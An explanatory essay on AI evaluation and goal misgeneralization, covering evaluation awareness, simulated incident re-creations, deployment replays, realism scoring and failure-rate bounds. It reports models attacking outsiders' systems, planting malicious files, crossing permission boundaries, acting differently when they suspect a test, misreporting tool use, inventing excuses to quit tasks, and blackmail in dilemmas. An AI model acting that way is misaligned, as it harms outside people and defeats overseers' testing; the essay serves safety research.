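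Regret depends on the reward, so a search with a faulty reward can discard the situations an evaluator wants to find. Suppose the office agent earns full reward whenever a meeting ends up with a room. When every room is taken, an agent that cancels a colleague's booking gets the best possible return, so its regret is zero and the adversary discards the situation. An agent that reports the problem instead has high regret, and training on that situation would teach it to cancel bookings.

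Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels and that the agent can train on those levels once the search finds them. They acknowledge that the reward may be wrong in such unusual cases. The assumption holds in the mazes, where reaching the cheese is always worth 1, but a designer who never imagined a full office is unlikely to have written a reward that handles it properly. The researchers suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels. Until such methods exist, people should check the reward in a sample of the situations found before training on them. The sample should include some situations with low regret, because a faulty reward can make regret low even when the agent fails.

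When the auditor is a language model, the judge's scoring instructions take the place of the reward. After its incidents, Anthropic added a score for biased reasoning, from 1 (best) to 10, and ran 12 scenarios five times each. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and Opus 5 about 1.7.

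## Making a test that the model does not treat as a test

A scenario can contain the right feature and still mislead an evaluator if the model recognizes the scenario as a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Tests differ from deployment, if only because nothing real depends on what the model does.

Evaluation awareness can distort results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it has noticed the test, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The measured rate of harm may therefore be too low if the model suspects a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its designers intend), or too high if it only believes that its surroundings are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues measure these two suspicions separately for this reason.

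Models often have the information they need to notice that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six. In January 2026, the outside evaluator Apollo Research ran preliminary tests on early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment. But the model mentioned being in a test so often that, according to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo could not properly evaluate its alignment.

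### Anthropic's simulated re-creations

Anthropic re-created the conditions of its four incidents in simulation, with an automated auditor playing the outside world. The security exercise had no solution in scope, and the researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like fake an identity, plant a malicious file, deceive a person or break into an outsider's system. In the coding tasks, they counted attempts to cross a boundary that blocked ordinary work.

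| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to cross a boundary in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The security figures come from 150 runs, so the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be due to chance. Mythos 5 was by far the worst in the security runs, but Sonnet 4.6 crossed boundaries more often in the coding tasks. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross a boundary in the coding tasks but did something severely harmful in a third of its security runs, so good behavior in one kind of work is evidently weak evidence of good behavior in another.

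In every severely harmful security run, the model treated the situation as at least partly fake. Mythos 5 concluded that the whole environment was a simulation in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it considered the infrastructure real but the people it met bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and did less harm even when they reached that conclusion.

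Anthropic distrusts the absolute rates for several reasons. The auditor was trying to provoke harm, and nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear permissions. The models may also have recognized the simulation, for example from messages that were supposed to come from people but sounded like the AI that wrote them. Even the ranking of the models depends partly on how the auditor works.

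A similar test by Järviniemi and colleagues gave very different rates from Anthropic's. They ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, each with a stated target, and recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Part of the difference probably comes from the narrower definition of harm. Mythos 5 was the worst model in both tests, but neither test establishes how often Opus 5 misbehaves in such situations.

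### A correct belief or a bad habit

The more reassuring interpretation is that the models correctly recognized the simulation. Breaking into a simulated company harms nobody, and people attack simulated opponents in games without being dangerous elsewhere. If a model takes harmful actions only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, a high rate of such actions in simulated tests is weak evidence of how it would act in deployment.

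The other interpretation is that acting harmfully whenever a situation looks simulated is itself the fault, because models cannot reliably tell simulated situations from real ones. Suppose a model does harm in 80% of the situations it believes are simulated and in none of those it believes are real. If it mistakes 1% of real situations for simulations, it will do harm in 0.8% of real situations. Such mistakes do occur in ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding of reasoning of this kind in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

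The mistake is also much more likely in some situations than in others. When Anthropic replayed the period when its internal research model debated whether the internet was real, the model wrongly concluded that it was simulated in 75% of replays. A model with the habit described above would then do harm in 60% of cases. The research model had lost its target and had no approved way to stop, which is the sort of situation in which a wrong goal does damage.

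The belief also may not cause the harm. A model that has already decided to attack may justify the attack by writing that everything is simulated. Every harmful run would then contain such a statement even if the belief made no difference. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of this in Mythos 5. When they asked it whether the software maintainer it had attacked was real, 90% of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was not, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments they recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

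They also edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model continued its attack in all 25 runs with the full set. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. These runs were simulated too, so the model might have recognized them as simulations, but its answers to direct questions usually described the harm as real.

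Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's output describes its surroundings as simulated. That seems right for deciding whether a fault exists. Estimating how often the fault will cause harm also requires knowing how often the model misclassifies real situations as simulated, which purely simulated tests cannot measure.

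### Good results from models that suspect a test

Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 in the AISI tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, though it identified the test's purpose in 45% when asked afterward. The newer models were considerably more likely to do both, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

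Good behavior and evaluation awareness may be hard to separate because training can increase both. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, which covers earlier work on OpenAI's o3, a researcher reports that some alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness. If someone always checks during training, the goals "respect other people's systems" and "respect them when someone may be checking" would earn the same reward.

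Low rates can also occur because an attack is too difficult. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the AISI test, but its stated reasons for not attacking were mainly practical obstacles. A test in which an attack is too difficult cannot show whether the model would refuse an easy one.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test look like real use is to start from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI now uses before releases:

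1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Count each type of bad behavior in the responses and use the rates as a forecast.
4. After release, make the same measurements on real conversations and check the forecast.

The researchers applied it to about 1.3 million conversations with users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. They then asked GPT-5.2 which records came from tests. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of records from traditional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were among the signs of a test.

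When the rate of a type of misbehavior changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all 20 types tracked for GPT-5.4, however, the method's forecasts did no better on the main statistical test than assuming no change from the previous model.

The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test software and the software that users had. Although the test used real conversations and the model rarely classified them as a test, the test still had an unmodeled feature.

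Replays also miss rare failures. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurred once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million would have only about a 10% chance of containing it.

A more serious limitation for an evaluator looking for triggers is that old conversations contain only situations that an earlier product encountered. If the office agent is the first version with access to payment cards, no old conversation will include a colleague's card that the agent could use. The main experiments also regenerated only one response per conversation, so they would not show a model whose reasoning gradually leads it to an attack over hundreds of actions.

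The method needs private records, and developers have far better access to those than outside evaluators. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.8 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough to be useful for chat, but they did not test a public substitute for agents.

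Two recent tests of GPT-6 Astra show why replays cannot replace constructed scenarios. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the AISI security challenges, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for Sol.

Both results may be accurate. Ordinary coding tasks probably seldom combine a stalled exercise with a vulnerable outsider, so they would provide little evidence about that trigger. But Astra stated in 89% of its AISI runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. Some of its attacks may therefore have depended on recognizing that the environment was simulated.

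### Scoring scenarios for realism

When no record contains the right situation, an evaluator has to construct it and can then measure how convincing it is. A common measure is the realism win rate, which Kissane and colleagues used for their coding audits. A model compares two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and chooses the more realistic one. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the test transcript about half the time.

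*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to improve a test while it runs. Before each step, Petri's auditor writes four drafts of its next action. A copy of the model under test criticizes the drafts, the auditor revises each one twice, and the copy picks the one that looks most like real use. This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

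Despite those gains, the newer models can still identify most of the tests. The score also depends on which model is judging. In a related experiment with the same auditor, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 picked ordinary tests over real transcripts 66% of the time, whereas Opus 4.7 did so 3% of the time. A scenario realistic enough for one model may therefore need more work for the next.

The extra drafts cost roughly as much as extending an audit from 30 turns to 235. When the researchers ran longer audits at a similar cost, they found more bad behavior, but in less realistic settings. An evaluator could reasonably use long audits to find possible triggers and then build realistic versions of the most worrying ones.

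Making a scenario realistic can also change what it tests. A judge rated how closely the audits of GPT-5.5 followed their instructions, and the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. The copy of GPT-5.5 that criticized the drafts rarely took the purpose of the test into account. An evaluator who wants to know what the office agent does when every room is taken can't find out from a more natural scenario with a free room.

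The models' behavior changed too, showing that greater realism can expose failures as well as remove false alarms. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found blatant wrongdoing and had nobody to consult. The realistic audits removed those conditions, and it raised its concerns with people inside the organization instead. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when they were obvious but went along with some that were part of routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning.

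A low score alone does not show whether to fix the task or the environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by each, using records of AISI staff working with a coding agent. If real users give the model the same odd task, it will probably be suspicious in deployment too, and the test remains representative. Ahlqvist and colleagues applied this idea by re-creating 50 real coding tasks. Even with the tasks unchanged, their best single technique produced a win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so much of the problem lay in the simulated environment.

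These scores measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it does so while working. Counting how often the model mentions a test misses any suspicion it leaves unstated. Using a copy of the model as critic and judge also gives the model some influence over its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of collusion, but they did not investigate it.

### Real tools with harmless consequences

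Another approach is to replace the simulated tools with working ones. This removes many small errors, such as implausibly fast replies, but a model that can act on live systems can also damage them. Williams and colleagues therefore combined working and simulated tools when they replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They restored a copy of the code from the time of each session, so commands that needed only the code could actually run. Another language model simulated the remaining results, using the original session, a database of past results and read-only access to network services.

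With this help, a GPT-5.4 model trying to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without it, the figure was 11.6%. The result applies to sessions for which OpenAI had saved the complete state of the code, which many organizations would not have.

Read-only access is not enough to test the actions that matter most here. To find out whether the office agent cancels a colleague's meeting, an evaluator has to let the cancellation appear to work. A private copy of the calendar program would allow that without affecting anyone, and the evaluator could add a payment card that the bank will always decline. Actors or another model would still have to write the colleagues' replies, and replies from either could reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

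If a test needs the real internet, a monitor can stop an action before it takes effect. Anthropic now runs one that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the run and alerts a person. A blocked attempt usually shows that the model would take the action, but not what it would have done next. Attempts that the monitor misses can still affect people outside the test.

### Comparing runs with and without suspicion

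Evaluators can also let the model sometimes suspect a test and measure how its behavior differs when it does. Suppose the office agent mentions a possible test in 60 of 100 runs, and cancels a colleague's booking in 6 of those 60 and in 16 of the other 40. The overall rate is 22%, but the rate in runs where the agent doesn't mention a test is 40%, which may be closer to what users would experience.

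That comparison can mislead, because the runs in which the agent was more suspicious may just have had clumsier scenarios. A better comparison adds or removes the cue at random and keeps everything else the same. The 40% may also be too low if the agent was suspicious in some of those runs without saying so.

In Anthropic's replays, evidence for or against a real internet barely changed what Mythos 5 did. The internal research model sometimes backed away, but it no longer did so when the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one or inserted a statement that the internet was simulated. A test that looks fake would therefore miss the little restraint that model had.

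Other research is also mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about tests changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect for each model and each kind of behavior.

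Editing the written reasoning does not remove a suspicion that the model never wrote down. Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress the suspicion by adjusting the network's activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests. They then used this technique to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. They could check the result because they had trained the difference into the model. With an ordinary model, nobody knows beforehand how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so it is hard to tell whether the adjustment removed the suspicion or changed something else.

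## Changing the training so that the goal holds

Once tests show that a feature makes a system follow the wrong goal, its developers can change the training so that the proxy goal earns less reward than the intended one. The most direct way is to vary the feature. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior, but robot policies have been harder to fix.

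### Varying the feature that was constant

In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, a simulated arm must grasp whichever of five objects an instruction names. To make remembered positions less useful, the researchers enlarged the patch of table where each object could appear and retrained the arm's policy for each patch size. In the hardest setting, an object could be anywhere on a 35 by 50 centimeter surface.

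They scored the choice of object separately from the grasp. These are the results for SmolVLA, a fairly small policy, over 100 test runs in each setting:

| Where each object could appear | Held the requested object at the end | Grasped any object during the run | Ended within 5 cm of the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| A patch of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
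| A patch of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere | 2% | 12% | 4% |

With the two larger patches, the arm almost always ended up beside the requested object, so most of its failures were in grasping. The patches barely overlapped, and the policy could still use them to choose the right object. Without patches, the arm rarely got near that object.

In the hardest setting, the policy succeeded in 15% of runs with one object on the table and 2% with two. The researchers therefore attribute the failures to the choice of object, but that can only be part of the explanation. The policy also lacks skill, since it failed in 85% of runs with only one object present.

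Another experiment separates the two problems better. It returned to the smallest patches and trained SmolVLA with each object in three of five places, so the policy saw every object and every place but not every combination. The policy grasped the requested object in 44% of runs with familiar combinations and in none with new ones. With new combinations, it still grasped something in 31% of runs, but it ended near the requested object in only 2%, down from 100%. The movements were no harder than before, so the policy had probably learned a short list of places for each object. Varying a feature too little in training may just replace one proxy with a slightly more complicated one.

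Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 barely helped in the hardest setting. SmolVLA stayed at 1% to 2%, and the larger policy π0.5 rose from 4% to 6%. Too little training may be partly responsible. The default settings use 30,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about 3.8 million examples, while the larger dataset contains about 5 million time steps. If the researchers kept those settings, training never used some of the additional data. The results also come from one kind of task in one simulator, and π0.7 did better at unusual instructions after training on much more varied data.

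Developers can let a program choose the variations, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with regret-based training. These researchers suggest that other ways of choosing levels, such as favoring diverse ones, might also help if they add enough distinguishing situations. All of these methods need a reward that is correct in the new situations.

### Asking a person which goal is meant

An older method replaces that reward with a person's answer to one question. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) first trained an agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the right-hand end of each level. They then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward, and recorded its first 50 steps in each.

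Their algorithm compared these recordings with the training situations and produced two candidate reward functions. Both fitted the training levels, but one gave high reward at the end of the level and the other at the coin. A person looked at a typical high-reward image for each candidate and picked the one that rewarded the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

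The algorithm is proprietary, but Armstrong and colleagues place it among methods that look for several different explanations of the same data. One such method, DivDis, trains a network to make several sets of predictions at once. Every set must fit the labeled examples, and training penalizes the sets for carrying the same information about unlabeled ones.

The researchers tested four agents on 50,000 levels with moved coins:

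| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Maximizes the average of the two candidates, without asking anyone | 65.4% |
| Trains on the candidate that the person chose | 71.7% |

Even the first agent does fairly well because the coin often lies in its path. It misses the coin in 44.5% of levels, and the last agent's miss rate is a little over a third lower. At least some of the improvement reflects a different goal, because the last agent turned back for a coin that the ordinary agent left behind. The overall score does not show whether its remaining failures came from a wrong goal or from dying on the way.

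The method saves the work of writing a reward for the new levels, but it does not identify the feature that changes. If the coin had still been at the end in all 50 exploratory levels, both candidate goals would have fitted every recording, and questions about the recordings could not have distinguished them. When several features change at once, two candidates may also be too few to include the intended goal.

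For the office agent, the question could be simple. A person would see one calendar in which the agent had cancelled a colleague's meeting to free a room, and another in which it had reported that every room was taken. Averaging the two candidates would be less useful here than in CoinRun, because the agent must either cancel the meeting or leave it in place, whereas moving right in CoinRun often brings the agent closer to both the coin and the end of the level.

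### Rewarding an agent for stopping

If every training task has a solution, an agent that finishes tasks by any means earns the same reward as one that would stop at a limit. Anthropic tries to separate the two by adding a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary training task impossible, and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. For example, the office agent might need a manager's approval for a purchase and never receive it.

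Anthropic had early versions of a few such environments when it trained Claude Mythos 5, but doubted their quality. There was weak evidence that they made the model lazier and little evidence that they helped. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version without the environments did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and its results were comparable to those of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

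The company is now reasonably confident that removing the environments was a mistake. It no longer thinks they were a major cause of laziness, and it believes that removing them probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. The tests behind the decision also didn't include impossible tasks with mixed signs of realism, where an ability to stop would have mattered most.

In a later comparison, Anthropic took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from partway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained a new copy from it with a broader set of alignment environments. On the 10-point scale for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the average scores were about 5.2 for the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the new copy.

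The released model improved by 1.1 points without these environments, so they may account for about 1.3 points of the new copy's 2.4-point improvement. This estimate is uncertain because other parts of the training differed. The released model's rewards also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions, and a model that learns to ask fewer questions may check less often whether it has permission. The broader set also included other tasks besides impossible ones, so the comparison does not show how much the impossible tasks contributed. The score measures how a model reasons, but a developer would also want to know how often it actually stops.

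This repair can itself create a proxy goal of giving up whenever a task looks difficult. Mythos 5 did something similar in training, making up an excuse to give up in 18.6% of the episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning.

A developer can guard against that by pairing each impossible task with a nearly identical one that has a solution. In one version of the office task, every room is taken, while in the other, a room is free on a different floor. An agent that cancels bookings loses reward in the first version, and one that gives up too easily loses it in the second. Some obstacles should appear late in a long task, since Anthropic's research model gave up less readily once it had begun looking for another way to reach its goal.

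### Whether a repair protects against other triggers

A developer who corrects a system's response to one trigger hopes that the system has learned something more general. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The failure began with a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, whereas the dilemmas gave the model tools and left it to act by itself. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on expectations it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI. The case is therefore related to goal misgeneralization, but there is no clear sign that reward had favored a particular proxy goal.

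They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each one misbehaved in the dilemmas:

| Additional training data | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
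| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The result in the second row is surprisingly poor, since every example showed the model resisting a temptation much like the ones in the test. Adding good reasons helped far more than the examples of good behavior had alone.

The models in the last two rows did equally well on the test but differed in separate automated audits. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehavior in the audits. The model trained on advice did better, although in its training data the user faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, showed the same weakness after training on test-like dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

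Unfamiliar data did not guarantee a good result, either. In the last of several rounds of drafting the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

Two other methods also generalized to the dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding unused tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations had a smaller effect. This is an easy way to vary a feature that training had held constant, and it helped even though the model never needed the tools.

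These experiments mostly used smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. Anthropic's view has become less optimistic. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

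The two accounts are compatible. Training on principles generalized further than training on cases, but it may still not generalize far enough. For instance, Mythos 5.1's respect for boundaries in simulated coding tasks did not extend to the security exercises. Biased reasoning is a more encouraging example. According to Anthropic, Opus 5's average score fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end, while the company was not closely tracking this behavior. The improvement must have come from training aimed at something else, though some of that training may have resembled the test.

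Results outside Anthropic's main models are also mixed. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) builds on an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh and colleagues, which found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved behavior on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough to improve the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

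Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation for such differences. They trained models first on documents about the models' intended principles, then on the usual examples of good behavior. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which principles they had read about. A set of repair examples, like a set of CoinRun levels, can therefore fit more than one goal, and earlier training influences which one the model learns. This also suggests why it helps to give reasons. A refusal to use a colleague's card fits the rules "don't use this card", "don't use cards" and "don't use what isn't yours", and an explanation can make the model more likely to learn the last.

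For robots, the held-out combinations of objects and places test the same question directly, and the repair did not carry over to them at all. Until a test shows otherwise, an evaluator should assume that fixing one trigger leaves the others in place.

### Keeping some tests out of training

Once developers use a situation to repair a model's goal, that situation is part of the training environment, and good behavior in it is much weaker evidence that the model has the intended goal. Suppose the office agent used to cancel colleagues' bookings when all the rooms were taken, and the developer trained it on hundreds of full calendars. If it now leaves bookings alone, it may have learned to respect other people's arrangements, or only to report a problem when the calendar is full. The developer can't tell which by testing it on another full calendar. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training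 can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

A test also loses value when developers use it to choose between versions, even if they train no version on it. Suppose 20 versions of an agent all misbehave 10% of the time, and the developer tests each in 100 runs. About 70% of the time, the best score will be 5% or lower by chance. The chosen version would probably misbehave in about 10% of runs on a fresh test.

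The simplest protection is to decide, before starting the repair, which tests to hold back. Holding back whole types of gap works better than splitting similar scenarios at random, which puts nearly the same situations in both halves. From the list for the office agent, a developer might train on full calendars and confusing email addresses, and hold back the colleague's payment card and the private medical appointment. If the agent stops cancelling meetings but still pays with the card, the repair was narrow.

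Holding gaps back means the agent gets no training on them, and some may be serious. A compromise is to train on one version of a serious gap and test on another that shares its logic but little else. For example, the developer could train on meeting rooms and test on delivery slots, where the agent can make space only by moving a colleague's parcel. Testing on new combinations is also useful, as in the robot experiment, where each object and each place appeared in training but some pairings appeared only in the test.

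Changing a test's format can reveal that a repair depends on wording or length. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents could use several public benchmarks to improve their methods, but the researchers judged the results on a held-out benchmark, multi-turn conversations, and models up to 4.7 times larger. The best methods still reduced the failures and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This is good evidence that a repair can survive a change of format, but weaker evidence about unknown triggers, because all ten failures were familiar enough to have benchmarks.

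Published scenarios can also leak into training, since language models learn from text on the internet. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models whose initial training ended before the dilemmas were published. For newer models, someone outside the training team can write the final tests, keep them private and record every use. If developers train on a model's failure in one of these tests, that test becomes part of the training and they need to replace it.

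Anthropic now faces this problem with impossible tasks. It has made its new security exercise a standard part of its tests before release, and it is expanding training that rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible. The more closely the training comes to resemble the exercise, the less we can learn from a good score about how a model will behave in other situations. Anthropic could also test whether a model has learned to respect limits in general by giving it tasks that have a permitted solution but an easier forbidden one.

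## Deciding on release when some gaps remain

A repaired system will usually still fail some of the tests its developers held back, and nobody can be sure the list of gaps is complete. Before release, someone has to estimate how much harm the known failures will do at full scale and limit the harm from gaps that nobody found.

### From test results to failures per day

The failure rate from any one gap is the chance that the feature occurs in use times the chance of failure when it does. Suppose that in 1 of 10,000 sessions, the only payment card the office agent can access belongs to a colleague, and that the agent uses it without permission in 30% of those sessions. That makes 3 failures per 100,000 sessions, or about 30 a day if the agent handles a million sessions a day.

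Random testing would probably miss this failure. Ten thousand random test sessions would include the situation about once, and there is about a 74% chance that none of them would fail. If the evaluator built the situation into 150 sessions, about 45 of them would fail.

However, the constructed test measures only how often the model fails once the situation arises. How often the situation arises has to come from usage records or a guess, and that number is often less certain. If the situation could plausibly arise in anywhere from 1 in 100,000 sessions to 1 in 1,000, the estimate ranges from 3 failures a day to 300, and more test runs will not narrow that range.

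The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies query volume by failure probability in the same way, but repeats the calculation under three definitions of failure. The narrowest covers only harmful responses, and the broadest includes gibberish. For the office agent, it makes sense to count completed payments and declined attempts separately, because a declined attempt costs nobody money but still shows what the agent would do with a working card.

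Running each scenario once is not enough, because a language model's output is partly random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to bypass their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely response to each request, 1.6% of the responses were harmful. When it gave 10,000 sampled responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. In a product that handles a million queries a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query happens once a day on average.

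### What a clean result shows

If a system fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If a system completes 150 independent runs without failing, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 2%.

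"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above 2%, the test would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean result. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 2%, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

| Clean result | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at a million sessions |
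|---|---|---|
| 150 sessions with the colleague's card | 2% when the situation arises | 2 |
| 3,000 sessions with the colleague's card | 0.1% when the situation arises | 0.1 |
| 10,000 random sessions | 0.03% of all sessions | 300 |
| 1 million random sessions | 0.0003% of all sessions | 3 |

The card tests are far more efficient, but they cover only one gap, and their daily figures assume the situation arises in exactly 1 of 10,000 sessions. Random sessions cover every kind of failure, provided they resemble real use.

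These bounds assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the 150 sessions consist of 15 scenarios with ten runs each, and the agent always does the same thing within a scenario. The evaluator then has only 15 independent results, and the bound rises from 2% to about 18%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when independence is in doubt, seeing some failures can allow an assessor's confidence in a bound to grow toward certainty. A plausible reason is that a perfect record could come from tests that merely repeat one another, whereas scattered failures show that the outcomes vary.

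Grading errors also weaken the evidence. If the grader misses half of all failures, 150 clean runs support an upper bound on the failure rate no tighter than 4%. A developer who tests many gaps should also expect some false reassurance. If 20 gaps each had a true failure rate of 2%, about one would still produce 150 clean runs.

Even a valid bound applies only to situations like those tested. If the card always belonged to someone on the user's team and the purchase always came early in the session, the result is weak evidence about cases involving a client's card or a purchase that comes up after hundreds of steps.

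### How many test miles a car would need

The same calculation becomes discouraging when failures are very rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The number of miles without a death needed to show a rate no higher than that is

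n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

where C is the confidence level and R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death. At 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

This is the best case, with no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. A safer car would need even longer because deaths would be less frequent. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would show that cars match the human injury rate.

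Waymo's fleet has now driven a comparable distance. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports 271 million driverless miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is good evidence about injuries, but Kalra and Paddock's standard for deaths requires slightly more miles, with no deaths in them. Waymo also drove those miles while running a robotaxi service whose software kept changing, so they could not have informed the original decision to release the service.

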